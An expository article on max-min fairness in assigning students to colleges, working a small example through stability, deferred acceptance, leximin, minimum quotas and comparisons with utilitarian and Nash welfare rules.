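# Max-min fairness in assigning students to colleges

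## What is being assigned, and what counts as good for a college?

Max-min fairness in college assignment is a rule for a central planner who decides which student goes to which college. The planner judges each possible assignment by how well its worst-served college does, and picks one that ranks highest by this measure. The rule belongs to matching theory, the part of economics and mathematics that studies how to pair members of two groups who care whom they are paired with. Such planners exist in Chile, Denmark and France, which all assign places in higher education through versions of a procedure called deferred acceptance, according to *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025).

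Gale and Shapley, in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted 2013), posed the college admissions problem with the aim of finding a stable assignment, in which no student and college would both prefer each other to what they have. Yiepnou Nana, Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Rawlsian Many-to-One Matching with Non-Linear Utility*, proposed the max-min objective for colleges that value a class as more than just the sum of its members. With such colleges, a stable assignment may not exist.

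### Students, colleges and quotas

The model has finite sets of students and colleges. Each college $c$ has a quota $q_c$, the largest number of students it may admit. An assignment, also called a matching, places each student in at most one college without exceeding any quota. Some students may go unplaced, and some places may stay empty. For an assignment $\mu$, $\mu(s)$ is the college that student $s$ gets and $\mu(c)$ is the set of students that college $c$ gets, so $|\mu(c)| \le q_c$ for every college.

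Each student ranks the colleges from best to worst, without ties, and may prefer having no place to attending some of them. The ranking doesn't depend on who else attends. Abdulkadiroğlu and Andersson (2022) concede in *School Choice* that this is a simplification, because families do care about their children's classmates. They keep the assumption because the theory is hard, and mostly impossible, to extend without it.

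A college utility $U_c$ assigns a number to every set of students that college $c$ might receive, with higher numbers for sets the college considers better. In this model, a college's preferences can therefore depend on the combination of students it receives, while a student's preferences depend only on which college they attend.

The running example has four students and two colleges, A and B, with two places each. Each college puts a value on each student, and its utility is the sum of the values of the students it admits.

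| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Student 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 10 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Value to B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Every student prefers college A to college B, and B to having no place. The two colleges also agree about which students are best. There are exactly enough places for all the students, and any difficulty comes from these shared preferences.

### Why a ranking of students is not enough

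In Gale and Shapley's model, a college only ranks individual students. A college with a quota above one must also compare groups of students, and Roth (1985) showed that a ranking of individuals does not determine many of those comparisons. For some years before that, the literature had more or less assumed that it did.

Roth proposed a modest condition linking a college's ranking of individual students to its preferences over groups. A college has *responsive* preferences if, whenever two groups differ in a single student, it prefers the group with the student it ranks higher. For example, a responsive college with two places prefers its second and fourth choices to its third and fourth. But responsiveness does not determine whether it prefers its first and fourth choices to its second and third.

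In the running example, college A is indifferent between students 1 and 4, whose total value is 10 + 3 = 13, and students 2 and 3, whose total value is 9 + 4 = 13. If A's value for student 1 were 12 instead of 10, A would prefer the first pair, and if it were 9.5, A would prefer the second. A ranks the four students in the same order in all three cases, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which pair A prefers.

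The max-min rule also requires numerical utilities because the planner must compare A's utility with B's to find which college is worst off. Even a complete ordering of groups does not allow that comparison.

### Three kinds of college utility

The simplest college utility is additive. College $c$ attaches a value $v_c(s)$ to each student $s$, and

$$U_c(G) = \sum_{s \in G} v_c(s)$$

for every group $G$. A college that adds up its entrants' exam scores has a utility of this kind. A student with a score of 70 adds 70 to the total, whoever else is in the class. The running example is additive too.

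Now take a college that would like a physicist. It values a first physicist at 10, a second at only 4, and a historian at 8. Two physicists together are worth 14 to it, and a physicist with a historian 18. Such a utility is submodular, which means that a student adds no more to a larger group than to a smaller group contained in it. In symbols, if $S \subseteq T$ and student $x$ is in neither, then

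$$U_c(S \cup \{x\}) - U_c(S) \;\ge\; U_c(T \cup \{x\}) - U_c(T).$$

*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) gives this definition for bidders who buy bundles of goods, and it carries over with students in place of goods. Additive utilities satisfy it with equality, so they count as submodular. Submodularity is a stronger condition than requiring that no group be worth more than the sum of its parts. Under the weaker condition, as Lehmann and colleagues point out, complementarities can still appear once the college already holds some students. Suppose any one student is worth 2 to a college, any two together are still worth 2, and three together are worth 4. However a group is split, its parts are worth at least as much as the whole. But a second student adds nothing and a third adds 2, so the extra value of a student rises as the class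 grows, which submodularity forbids.

A general set utility need not obey either condition. Abdulkadiroğlu and Andersson mention a school that wants a quarterback for its football team only if it can also get an offensive guard, and vice versa. If either player alone is worth 0 and the two together are worth 10, the guard adds nothing to an empty team but adds 10 to a team that has a quarterback.

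With utilities like these, it may not make sense to ask which student is better, even though the utility ranks sets of students. *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (Kleine Buening, Segal and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four candidates for a team of two. Alice and Bob together are worth 2, Alice and Carlos 1, Carlos and David 1, and every other pair 0. Bob is a better choice than Carlos if the other member is Alice, but a worse one if it is David, who is disruptive with anyone except Carlos.

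Yiepnou Nana and colleagues call any utility that is not a sum over students *non-linear*, which includes both the physicist case and the quarterback case. In their simulations, a group's utility is the sum of two parts. The first is one divided by the group's place in the college's list of acceptable groups, so a second-ranked group gets 1/2. The second is a weight $\lambda_c$ times the share of pairs in the group whose members come from different backgrounds. With a weight of 1, a second-ranked group of two physicists and one historian scores 1/2 + 2/3, or about 1.17, because two of its three pairs are mixed. A group that is not on the list scores 0.

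This formula treats a single student as maximally diverse, so a lone student in fourth place on the list scores 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 and beats that second-ranked class of three. Probably few admissions offices think this way, but "a college that values diversity" can describe many different utilities, some of them strange.

There is good reason to think that real institutions care about groups. Abdulkadiroğlu and Andersson describe schools in New York City that aim to take 16 percent of their entrants from the top of the range of English scores, 68 percent from the middle and 16 percent from the bottom. No ranking of individuals can express that aim. *Maximally Diverse Stable Matchings* (Csáji and Sun, 2026) adds the example of refugee resettlement programmes that try to keep families together.

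*Distributional Preferences for Market Design* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) shows how easily such aims make one applicant's admission depend on who else applies. Suppose a school has two seats, one reserved for a low-income student and one for a minority student, and its top applicant is both. If she counts toward both reserves, the second seat can go to the next applicant in order of priority, who belongs to neither group. If she hadn't applied, the school would have filled its reserves with two other students and rejected him.

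All this supports the view that colleges have preferences over groups of students, but not quite the view that they have utilities. Echenique and colleagues allow a school's preferences to be incomplete, so a school may have no opinion on whether an all-low-income class is better or worse than an all-minority class. Numerical utilities rule this out because any two numbers can be compared. The max-min model therefore assumes that every college can compare any two possible classes, which is a stronger assumption than the evidence on admissions policies warrants.

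### Blocking pairs and justified envy

A student and a college form a blocking pair if the student prefers the college to her own assignment and the college would gain by admitting her, either to a free place or in place of a student it now holds. An assignment is stable if it has no blocking pair. Most definitions also require that nobody be matched with a partner they would rather go without. The running example always meets this requirement because every student and every college is acceptable to the other side.

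Suppose the planner assigns students 1 and 3 to A, and students 2 and 4 to B. Student 2 prefers A to B, and A prefers student 2, whom it values at 9, to student 3, whom it values at 4. The assignment is unstable because A and student 2 could agree that student 2 will take student 3's place.

Student 2 also has what Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003), in *School Choice*, call justified envy, meaning that she prefers to her own college one that admitted someone it ranks below her. A stable assignment has no justified envy, but an assignment with no justified envy can still be unstable if a college has empty places. For example, if A leaves a place empty by admitting only student 1 while student 2 is at B, then student 2 and A form a blocking pair, even though A has admitted nobody it ranks below her.

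Justified envy and the max-min rule for colleges suit different institutions. Justified envy comes from the study of public schools, where a school's ordering of pupils may only reflect legal priorities for siblings or neighbours. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez distinguish these schools, which are merely "objects" for students to consume, from colleges in college admissions, which are agents with preferences of their own. The max-min rule presupposes that colleges are such agents, since it is hard to see how a college that is only a stock of seats could be badly off.

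A planner should want stability because, as Gale and Shapley argued, a blocking pair has both the motive and the means to upset the plan. There is some evidence that this happens. Abdulkadiroğlu and Andersson cite Alvin Roth's comparison of centralised entry-level labour markets, in which most of those that produced stable matchings kept running and most of the others were abandoned. They also report that under New York's old, unstable system, some high schools hid places from the planner to fill them privately afterwards. None of these cases involved a planner trying to help the worst-off college, but the temptation to bypass the planner would be much the same.

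### Deferred acceptance

When colleges judge students one at a time, a stable assignment always exists. Gale and Shapley proved this by giving a procedure that finds one. Every student applies to her first choice. Each college puts its best applicants on a waiting list, up to its quota, and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. Each college then compares the new applicants with the students on its list, keeps the best up to its quota, and rejects the others, even if they were already on the list. This repeats until no rejected student has another college to apply to. The procedure is called deferred acceptance because colleges admit the students on their lists only at the end. The idea was in use before it was published. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (Roth, 2007) traces a similar method to the clearinghouse that has placed most new American doctors since the early 1950s.

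To see why the result is stable, suppose a student prefers some college to the one she ends up with. She must have applied there earlier, and the college must have rejected her because it had a full list of students it ranked higher. Its list can only have improved since, so it still does not want her. This argument assumes that the college's opinion of her does not depend on who else applies. For example, a college that wants a guard for its football team only if it also gets a quarterback may reject the guard, then regret it when the quarterback applies.

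In the running example, the procedure takes two rounds. All four students apply to A, which holds students 1 and 2 and rejects 3 and 4. Students 3 and 4 then apply to B, which has two free places and holds both students. A's utility is 10 + 9 = 19, and B's is 2 + 1 = 3.

Different stable assignments can favour different sides. Gale and Shapley proved that when students apply to colleges, every student does at least as well as in any other stable assignment, and that when colleges make the offers instead, the result is the stable assignment that is best for colleges. B would fare no better if the colleges made the offers, because both colleges would make offers to students 1 and 2, both students would choose A, and B would then make offers to 3 and 4.

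No other assignment is stable. If student 1 or student 2 is anywhere but A, then A has either an empty place or a student it values less, and the missing student would rather be at A. So A must have both. Students 3 and 4 would each rather be at B than nowhere, and B would rather have them than empty places, so B must have both of them. A gets the best possible pair of students, which leaves B with the worst pair that would fill its two places.

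## What does the max-min objective ask for, and what does it guarantee?

The only stable assignment in the running example gives college A a utility of 19 and college B a utility of 3. A planner who follows the max-min rule looks for an assignment that makes the lower of the two utilities as high as possible.

Yiepnou Nana and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. For each college $c$ and student $s$ there is a variable $x_{c,s}$, which equals 1 if $c$ admits $s$ and 0 if it does not. The planner solves

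$$\max_{x}\ \min_{c}\ U_c(\{s : x_{c,s}=1\})$$

subject to

$$\sum_{c} x_{c,s} \le 1 \ \text{ for every student } s, \qquad \sum_{s} x_{c,s} \le q_c \ \text{ for every college } c, \qquad x_{c,s} \in \{0,1\}.$$

The first constraint limits each student to one place, and the second keeps each college within its quota. Because the variables can only be 0 or 1, the planner cannot split a student between two colleges. The running example has eight variables, and the stable assignment sets $x_{A,1}$, $x_{A,2}$, $x_{B,3}$ and $x_{B,4}$ to 1 and the other four to 0. The problem does not include students' preferences.

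### The six full assignments

The running example has 63 permitted assignments, including those that leave some students without a place. Only six place everyone, and the planner can ignore the other 57. If a student has no place, A or B has a free one. Both colleges put a positive value on every student, so filling that place raises one college's utility without lowering the other's. This shortcut fails for some set utilities. Under the diversity formula in Yiepnou Nana and colleagues' simulations, a college can lose utility by admitting one more student, so a max-min assignment might leave out a student for whom there is room.

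| Students at A | Students at B | A's utility | B's utility | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 3 | 1, 4 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 4 | 1, 3 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The planner finds the lowest utility in each row, then picks the row where it is highest. The max-min value is 7, and the max-min assignment sends students 3 and 4 to A and students 1 and 2 to B. Compared with deferred acceptance, every student switches colleges, and A's utility falls from 19 to 7 so that B's can rise from 3 to 7.

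### Why the order of the two steps matters

The worst-off college can differ from one assignment to another, so the max-min rule is not the same as doing whatever is best for B. B is worst off in five of the six rows and level with A in the last. But if the planner sent students 1 and 2 to B and student 3 to A, and left student 4 out, A would be worst off, with 4 to B's 7. In *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, Endriss (2010) describes the aim as raising the utility of the worst-off member, "whoever that may end up being".

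An example from the same notes shows what goes wrong if the planner picks the worst-off agent once and keeps favoring that agent. Three agents share four goods. One allocation gives them utilities of 10, 28 and 25, so the first agent is worst off. That agent gets 10 from each good, so the planner helps it most by giving it all four, which changes the utilities to 40, 0 and 25. The second agent is now worst off, and the lowest utility has dropped from 10 to 0.

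A different mistake is to take the maximum before the minimum. This means finding the best that each college could get if the assignment suited that college alone, then taking the lowest of these figures. Suppose two colleges want the same student and no one else, and each values her at 10. Each could get 10 on its own, so this calculation gives 10. But only one college can have her, so every assignment leaves at least one college with 0, and the max-min value is 0.

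The reversed calculation can never give a lower figure than the correct one, because no college does better in any assignment than in its own favourite, so it is useful as a check. In the running example, A's best possible utility is 19 and B's is 4 + 3 = 7, so no assignment can raise the minimum utility above 7. The last row of the table reaches 7, so a planner who found it first would not need to check the other assignments.

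### The threshold reading

Equivalently, the max-min value is the highest level $T$ such that some permitted assignment gives every college at least $T$. In *Fairly Wired*, Hartman, Baghel and colleagues (2025) state a problem about electricity shortages in this form, looking for the largest share $r$ such that every household can have power for at least $r$ of the time.

In the running example, all six full assignments pass at $T = 3$, five pass at 4, four at 5, two at 6 and one at 7. None passes above 7.

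When each college has one place and there are as many students as colleges, the test takes a simple form. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (Glazner and Leshem, 2026) states it for agents and goods. A line joins a college and a student whenever the college values the student at $T$ or more. The level $T$ can be achieved exactly when the lines contain a perfect matching, which pairs every college with a different student along the lines. Suppose A and B have one place each and only students 1 and 2 apply. At $T = 4$ there are lines from A to both students and from B to student 1, so A can take student 2 and B can take student 1. B values its best applicant at 4, so it has no lines at $T = 5$, and the max-min value is 4.

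With larger quotas, lines between individuals are no longer enough to show whether a college can reach a given value. In the full example, B reaches 7 with two students worth 4 and 3 to it, though neither alone would bring it to 7.

### What the rule guarantees

Let $m$ be the max-min value. In a max-min assignment, every college has a utility of at least $m$, and in any permitted assignment, at least one college has a utility of $m$ or less. So no other permitted assignment can make all the colleges better off, since that would raise the lowest utility above $m$.

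A max-min assignment also always exists, however complicated the colleges' utilities are, because there are finitely many permitted assignments and one of them must have the highest floor. This is an advantage over stability, since a stable assignment may not exist when colleges judge whole groups of students.

The guarantee only compares the chosen assignment with the other permitted ones. A college can still end up very badly off under the max-min rule, but only if every permitted assignment leaves some college at least that badly off. For example, one of the two colleges that want the same student gets nothing it wants, whatever the planner does. Yiepnou Nana and colleagues say that under the rule "no college receives an extremely bad outcome", but this doesn't follow from the guarantee.

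An absolute guarantee needs assumptions about the utilities. Glazner and Leshem point out that if every agent puts a positive value on every good, and there are at least as many goods as agents, then the max-min value is above zero and every max-min allocation gives each agent something. The same reasoning applies to colleges with additive utilities. If there are at least as many students as colleges, the planner can give each college one student, which puts every college's utility above zero. An assignment that leaves a college empty gives that college zero, so it cannot be max-min optimal. This guarantee is weak, because a college with 200 places might still get only one student.

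The max-min value depends a great deal on how much the colleges disagree about the students. Glazner and Leshem study equal numbers of agents and goods, with each agent's value for each good drawn independently from the same distribution. For a broad class of distributions, they prove that as the number of agents $N$ grows, the max-min value divided by $x$ tends to 1, where $x$ is the level that a single draw exceeds with probability $\ln N / N$. For 1,000 single-place colleges and 1,000 students, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, $x$ is about 0.993. Each college values about seven students above that level on average, which is roughly the point at which a perfect matching becomes likely.

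If the 1,000 colleges agree completely on each student's value, some college has to take the student with the lowest value, typically around 0.001. Every assignment that fills all the places therefore has the same minimum value, so the max-min rule can't help choose between them.

College admissions can be closer to the second case. *On Achieving Fairness and Stability in Many-to-One Matchings* (Narang, Biswas and Narahari, 2020) describes engineering admissions in India, where over two million students sat the central entrance exam in 2021. The colleges all rank applicants by this exam, and nearly all the students rank the colleges in the same order. Top students ignore the newer colleges, even those with enough capacity and competitive quality, and the resulting poor reputation puts off the next year's applicants. This is a good reason to want a higher floor, but it also suggests that the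 floor may not rise very far, because the number of top students is limited. Larger quotas give the planner more options, since a college can take one strong student and one weak one, or two in the middle.

### When the floor is stuck at zero

If the running example had a third college, C, that valued every student at 0, C's utility would be 0 in every assignment. A's and B's utilities are never negative, so the lowest utility would always be 0, and every permitted assignment would attain the max-min value of 0. Under the max-min rule, it would be equally good to give A and B utilities of 7 each, to give them 19 and 3, or to leave all four students unassigned.

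Leaving out colleges like C, which nothing can help, doesn't always raise the floor above zero. Suppose colleges D and E both want only student 1, college F wants only student 2, and each has one place and values the student it wants at 10. Either D or E must get 0, so every assignment counts as max-min. The planner may therefore send student 1 to F and student 2 to D, which leaves all three colleges with 0, even though sending student 1 to D and student 2 to F would give two of them 10.

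In *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019) assume that every agent values the full set of goods at 1, which excludes agents who want nothing. They still find that, with three or more agents, the total utility of a max-min allocation can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest possible total.

Zeros can realistically arise in college admissions. Yiepnou Nana and colleagues' simulations score unlisted groups 0, so all assignments tie at zero if none of them gives every college a group from its list. A planner who refuses to send students to colleges they find unacceptable faces the same problem if some college is unacceptable to every student.

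A max-min value just above zero guarantees little more than a value of zero. Suppose C has one place and values every student at 0.01. The max-min value is now 0.01, and the planner can reach it by giving each college at least one student. The planner could send student 1 to C, student 3 to A and student 4 to B, leaving student 2 without a place even though A values her at 9 and has a free place.

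### Leximin

The usual remedy is leximin, which raises the lowest utility first, then the second lowest as far as possible without lowering the first, and so on up the list. Hartman and colleagues define it with sorted lists. For an assignment $\mu$, let $u^{\uparrow}(\mu)$ be the list of college utilities from lowest to highest, and let $u^{\uparrow}_k(\mu)$ be the $k$-th number in it. Leximin ranks $\mu$ above $\nu$ if there is a position $k$ such that

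$$u^{\uparrow}_k(\mu) > u^{\uparrow}_k(\nu) \quad \text{and} \quad u^{\uparrow}_j(\mu) = u^{\uparrow}_j(\nu) \ \text{ for all } j < k.$$

A leximin assignment is one that has no other ranked above it. There may be several.

Bouveret and Lemaître, in *Finding Leximin-Optimal Solutions using Constraint Programming*, compare the utilities (4, 10, 3, 5) with (4, 3, 6, 6). Sorted, these become (3, 4, 5, 10) and (3, 4, 6, 6). The first two positions are equal, and in the third 6 is greater than 5, so the second list ranks higher. The 10 makes no difference because the comparison stops at the first position where the lists differ. Who gets which utility doesn't matter either, because sorting discards that information.

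Leximin restores the earlier answer when college C values nobody. The six full assignments of students to A and B have sorted lists ranging from (0, 3, 19) to (0, 7, 7), and (0, 7, 7) is the best because it has the highest second number. The empty assignment, at (0, 0, 0), comes last. In the example with D, E and F, leximin picks an assignment with the list (0, 10, 10). Leximin overcomes what Bouveret and Lemaître call the "drowning effect", in which one very low utility hides every difference above it under plain max-min.

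Leximin assignments are also Pareto efficient for the colleges, which means that no permitted assignment would make one college better off without making another worse off. If there were such an assignment, no number in the sorted list of utilities would be lower than before, and at least one would be higher. The new assignment would be ahead at the first position where the two lists differ, so the original could not have been a leximin assignment. *Envy-freeness up to one item* (2020) credits Plaut and Roughgarden with this observation. Narang and colleagues mention it for additive values, but the argument doesn't require additivity.

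A max-min assignment is not always Pareto efficient. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) gives the example of the utilities (1, 0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0.8, 0.1). The first list is better for one party and worse for nobody, but both have a minimum of 0.1, so they are equally good under max-min. Every leximin assignment is Pareto efficient and is also a max-min assignment, so there is always at least one Pareto efficient max-min assignment. If there is only one max-min assignment, as in the original running example, it must be efficient.

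The max-min objective depends only on the colleges' utilities, so an assignment can be Pareto efficient for the colleges even if swapping two students would please both students and leave every college's utility unchanged. Narang and colleagues avoid this by putting students and colleges into one sorted list, so the worst-off party may be a student.

Leximin still gives absolute priority to whoever is lowest. In the earlier case where C has one place and values each student at 0.01, leximin requires the planner to give C a student. The best way to do this is to send student 4 to C, student 2 to A, and students 1 and 3 to B, which gives A a utility of 9 and B a utility of 6. When C valued each student at 0, the leximin assignment gave A and B 7 each. B therefore loses a full point so that C can gain 0.01. A planner might reasonably find this absurd, at least if a point means the same to both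 colleges.

There is some practical experience with leximin in education, though in allocating classrooms rather than students. In *Leximin Allocations in the Real World*, Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah worked with a large Californian school district on allocating unused classrooms in public schools to charter schools. They used a randomised version of leximin and proved that, in their setting, it is Pareto optimal and envy-free, and that no group of participants can gain by misreporting what they want. These results do not carry over directly to college admissions, because students, unlike classrooms, have preferences about where they are assigned.

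### A utility floor and a minimum headcount

Many planners already protect weak institutions more simply by setting a minimum quota, the smallest number of students a college must receive. A quota protects a college's enrollment but not its utility. In the running example, all six full assignments fill both colleges, so a minimum quota of two would rule out none of them, including the one that leaves B with a utility of 3.

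A utility floor also doesn't ensure a minimum headcount. Student 1 alone would give A a utility of 10, well above the max-min value, but a college with one student may not be able to run its courses. The two kinds of floor are the same if every college values every student at 1, since utility is then the number of students. Otherwise, a planner who cares about both can add a minimum quota to the constraints and apply the max-min rule to the assignments that remain. The max-min value may then be lower, because there are fewer assignments to choose from.

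A minimum headcount makes most sense where an institution can't function below a certain size. Fragiadakis, Iwasaki and colleagues (2015), in *Strategyproof Matching with Minimum Quotas*, mention Hungarian college programmes, rural hospitals and branches of the United States Army. Some authorities have tried to reach their minimums indirectly, by lowering the maximum elsewhere. Japan cut the number of places for new doctors in cities such as Tokyo so that more of them would apply to rural hospitals. Lowering maximums can waste places. Fragiadakis and colleagues imagine 100 students and ten schools, each with room for 20 students and a minimum of five. A cap of ten per school fills every minimum, but if all the students most want the same school, ten of its places stay empty even though the other schools could meet their minimums without those ten students.

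Minimum quotas can also conflict with stability. According to *Envy-freeness and Relaxed Stability under lower quotas* (2019), every stable matching of doctors to hospitals gives a particular hospital the same number of doctors, so if one stable matching leaves a hospital short, they all do. Hu and Garg (2021), in *Minimal Envy Matchings in the Hospitals/Residents Problem with Lower Quotas*, note that even if places are allowed to go to waste, there may be no matching that meets the minimums and is free of justified envy. They prove that meeting the minimums with as little envy as possible is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

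Fragiadakis and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two students and three schools that have one place each. Both students like school 1 least, but it must receive one of them. Each student's favourite school ranks the other student higher, so if one student goes to school 1 and the other gets her favourite school, the student at school 1 has justified envy.

Two procedures always fill every school's minimum, provided that every student and school is acceptable to the other side and there are enough students to fill the minimums and enough places for all students. Both are strategyproof, meaning that no student can gain by misreporting her preferences. The first divides each school's places into regular ones, as many as its minimum, and extended ones. It then runs a form of deferred acceptance that limits how many students can hold extended places across all the schools, so the remaining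 students must fill the regular places. It rules out justified envy but may leave wanted places empty. The second holds back enough students to fill any unmet minimums, assigns the others by deferred acceptance, and repeats this until everyone has a place. It leaves no wanted places empty but may leave some students with justified envy.

If students will accept only some of the options, meeting the minimums may be impossible. *Matchings under One-Sided Preferences with Soft Quotas* (Santhini, Ravi and Nasre, 2026) therefore replaces strict quotas with a target range for each post. A post's deviation is the number of applicants by which it falls short of or exceeds that range. The paper gives efficient algorithms for minimising either the total deviation or the largest one.

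Minimising the largest deviation is similar to the max-min rule, and it also has a drowning effect, because once a deviation of one is unavoidable somewhere, the objective does not penalise a deviation of one anywhere else. In an example with seven applicants and seven posts, two posts must each miss their range by one. Among the matchings that minimise the largest deviation, the one that best suits the applicants' preferences has a total deviation of 4, twice the minimum. The extra deviation benefits the applicants in this case, since that matching places all seven of them, while the corresponding matching with the smallest total deviation places only five.

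## How does it differ from maximising the colleges' total utility?

A planner could combine all the colleges' utilities into one figure instead of looking only at the worst-off college. A utilitarian assignment maximises the sum of the utilities, $\sum_c U_c(\mu(c))$, and a Nash assignment maximises their product, $\prod_c U_c(\mu(c))$. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations*, trace the Nash objective to John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining.

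In the running example, the three rules choose three different assignments.

| Students at A | Students at B | Utilities of A and B | Lowest | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 19, 3 | 3 | 22 | 57 |
| 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 14, 4 | 4 | 18 | 56 |
| 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 13, 5 | 5 | 18 | 65 |
| 2, 3 | 1, 4 | 13, 5 | 5 | 18 | 65 |
| 2, 4 | 1, 3 | 12, 6 | 6 | 18 | 72 |
| 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 7, 7 | 7 | 14 | 49 |

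The first row, the stable assignment, has the largest sum, and the fifth row has the largest product. The max-min assignment, in the last row, has the smallest sum and the smallest product of the six.

Students 1 and 2 are each worth 6 more to A than to B, and students 3 and 4 are each worth 2 more. B values all four students at 10 in total, so the total utility is 10 plus the differences for the two students A gets. A utilitarian planner therefore assigns students 1 and 2 to A, without considering that B is already the poorer college.

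### Which trades each rule accepts

In the stable assignment, college A has a utility of 19 and college B has a utility of 3. Swapping students 1 and 4 lowers A's utility by 7 and raises B's by 3. A utilitarian planner rejects the swap because A loses more than B gains. A planner who maximises the product of the utilities accepts it, because B's utility doubles while A keeps 63 percent of its own, which raises the product by about a quarter.

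Swapping students 2 and 3 as well lowers A's utility by another 5, from 12 to 7, and raises B's by 1, from 6 to 7. The Nash planner stops before this swap because B's gain of a sixth doesn't make up for A's loss of more than two fifths. The max-min planner makes the swap, and would do so however much A lost, provided A stayed above 6.

Chen and colleagues note that multiplying all of one college's values by ten would not change the Nash planner's choice, because that planner considers only proportions. The same rescaling could change the utilitarian or the max-min choice, so those two rules depend more on whether the colleges' units are comparable.

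### One family of rules

All three rules belong to a single family, the power means. For $n$ colleges with positive utilities $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and a number $p$ other than 0, the power mean is

$$W_p(u) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} u_c^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, which ranks assignments in the same order as the sum. As $p$ approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks them in the same order as the product. Lower values of $p$ give more weight to colleges with lower utility. If A has twice B's utility, a very small gain to B counts as much as a gain to A that is $2^{1-p}$ times as large. This multiple is 1 at $p = 1$, 2 at $p = 0$, and 1,024 at $p = -9$.

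In the limit, only the lowest utility counts. To see why, let $m$ be the lowest utility and let $p$ be negative. Raising a number to a negative power makes small numbers large, so $m^p$ is the largest term in the sum. The average of the $n$ terms is then at most $m^p$ and at least $m^p/n$. Taking the $1/p$ power reverses the order, which gives

$$m \;\le\; W_p(u) \;\le\; n^{1/|p|}\, m.$$

As $p$ goes to minus infinity, $n^{1/|p|}$ goes to 1 and $W_p$ is squeezed down to $m$.

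The economist Anthony Atkinson used the same family to measure income inequality, and called $1-p$ the degree of inequality aversion. Glazner and Leshem describe the equivalent scale in engineering, where the parameter is $\alpha$. The scale gives the sum at $\alpha = 0$, the product at $\alpha = 1$, and max-min in the limit as $\alpha$ goes to infinity.

In the running example, a planner chooses the utilitarian assignment for $p$ between 1 and about 0.32, the Nash assignment for $p$ between about 0.32 and −4.1, and the max-min assignment below that. So a planner with strong but finite inequality aversion would choose 7 and 7 here. At $p = -4.1$, a small gain to one college counts about 34 times as much as the same gain to a college with twice its utility.

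*The Cost of EFX* (2026), which uses power means to study how much a limit on envy reduces welfare, points out that for any $p$ at or below 0, one agent with a utility of zero makes the measure zero. The Nash rule therefore also has the drowning effect, but only when an agent's utility is zero. When every assignment leaves someone with nothing, Bei and colleagues first maximise the number of agents with positive utility, then maximise the product of those agents' utilities. If a third college valued none of the students, their version would still give A and B utilities of 12 and 6.

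### Hammond equity

The principle that separates leximin from the sum is called Hammond equity, after the economist Peter Hammond. Suppose two assignments differ only for two colleges, and one of these is worse off than the other in both assignments. Then the planner should choose the assignment that the worse-off college prefers. In symbols, let $u$ and $v$ be the lists of utilities in the two assignments, with $u_k = v_k$ for every college $k$ other than $i$ and $j$. The principle states that

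$$v_i < u_i < u_j < v_j \quad \text{implies that } u \text{ is better than } v.$$

Hammond equity does not depend on the sizes of the poorer college's gain and the richer college's loss. In the running example, utilities of 12 and 6 must be better than 19 and 3, because $3 < 6 < 12 < 19$. The sum gives the opposite ranking, 22 against 18. The product agrees with Hammond equity in this case but not always, since it ranks 19 and 3 above 14 and 4, by 57 to 56. Any power mean with a finite $p$ violates Hammond equity in some cases, because any given loss to the richer college outweighs a small enough gain to the poorer one.

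Hammond proved in 1976 that this principle, together with some much less controversial ones, leaves leximin as the only possible rule. d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, set out a version of the theorem and credit Hammond with the argument. They consider a rule that turns any possible list of individual utilities, for at least three options, into a complete ranking of the options. Leximin is the only such rule that satisfies four conditions:

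- *Independence*: the ranking of two options depends only on the utilities in those two options.
- *Strong Pareto*: if nobody is worse off in one option and somebody is better off, that option is better.
- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter who has which utility.
- *Hammond equity*, as above.

Together, the conditions rank utilities of 7 and 7 above 12 and 6. Hammond equity doesn't apply directly, because it requires the poorer college to stay strictly poorer. But it does imply that 6.9 for A and 6.5 for B is better than 12 and 6, and strong Pareto implies that 7 and 7 is better still. No assignment in the example gives 6.9 and 6.5, but the step is valid because the rule has to cover every possible list of utilities. Plain max-min isn't in the theorem because it fails strong Pareto.

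For utilitarianism, d'Aspremont and Gevers keep the first three conditions and replace Hammond equity with a condition about information. The ranking must stay the same when a constant is added to an individual's utility in every option, even if the constant differs between individuals, and when everyone's utility is multiplied by the same positive number. The planner can therefore compare gains and losses but not levels. The sum is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. Max-min fails the new condition. If B's utility were 10 higher in every assignment, the lowest utility would be greatest when A has students 1 and 3, which would give each college a utility of 14.

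They prove a second theorem, about leximin, which uses the opposite condition on information. Now the ranking must stay the same whenever the planner applies one increasing function to everybody's utility, which preserves comparisons of levels but not of gains. The sum fails this test. If we replace every utility in the running example by its logarithm, the largest sum moves from the first row to the fifth, because adding logarithms ranks the rows by the product of the original utilities. Along with independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, the theorem assumes that individuals who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the ranking. These conditions leave only leximin and its mirror image, leximax, which gives priority to the best-off, and a last condition simply excludes leximax.

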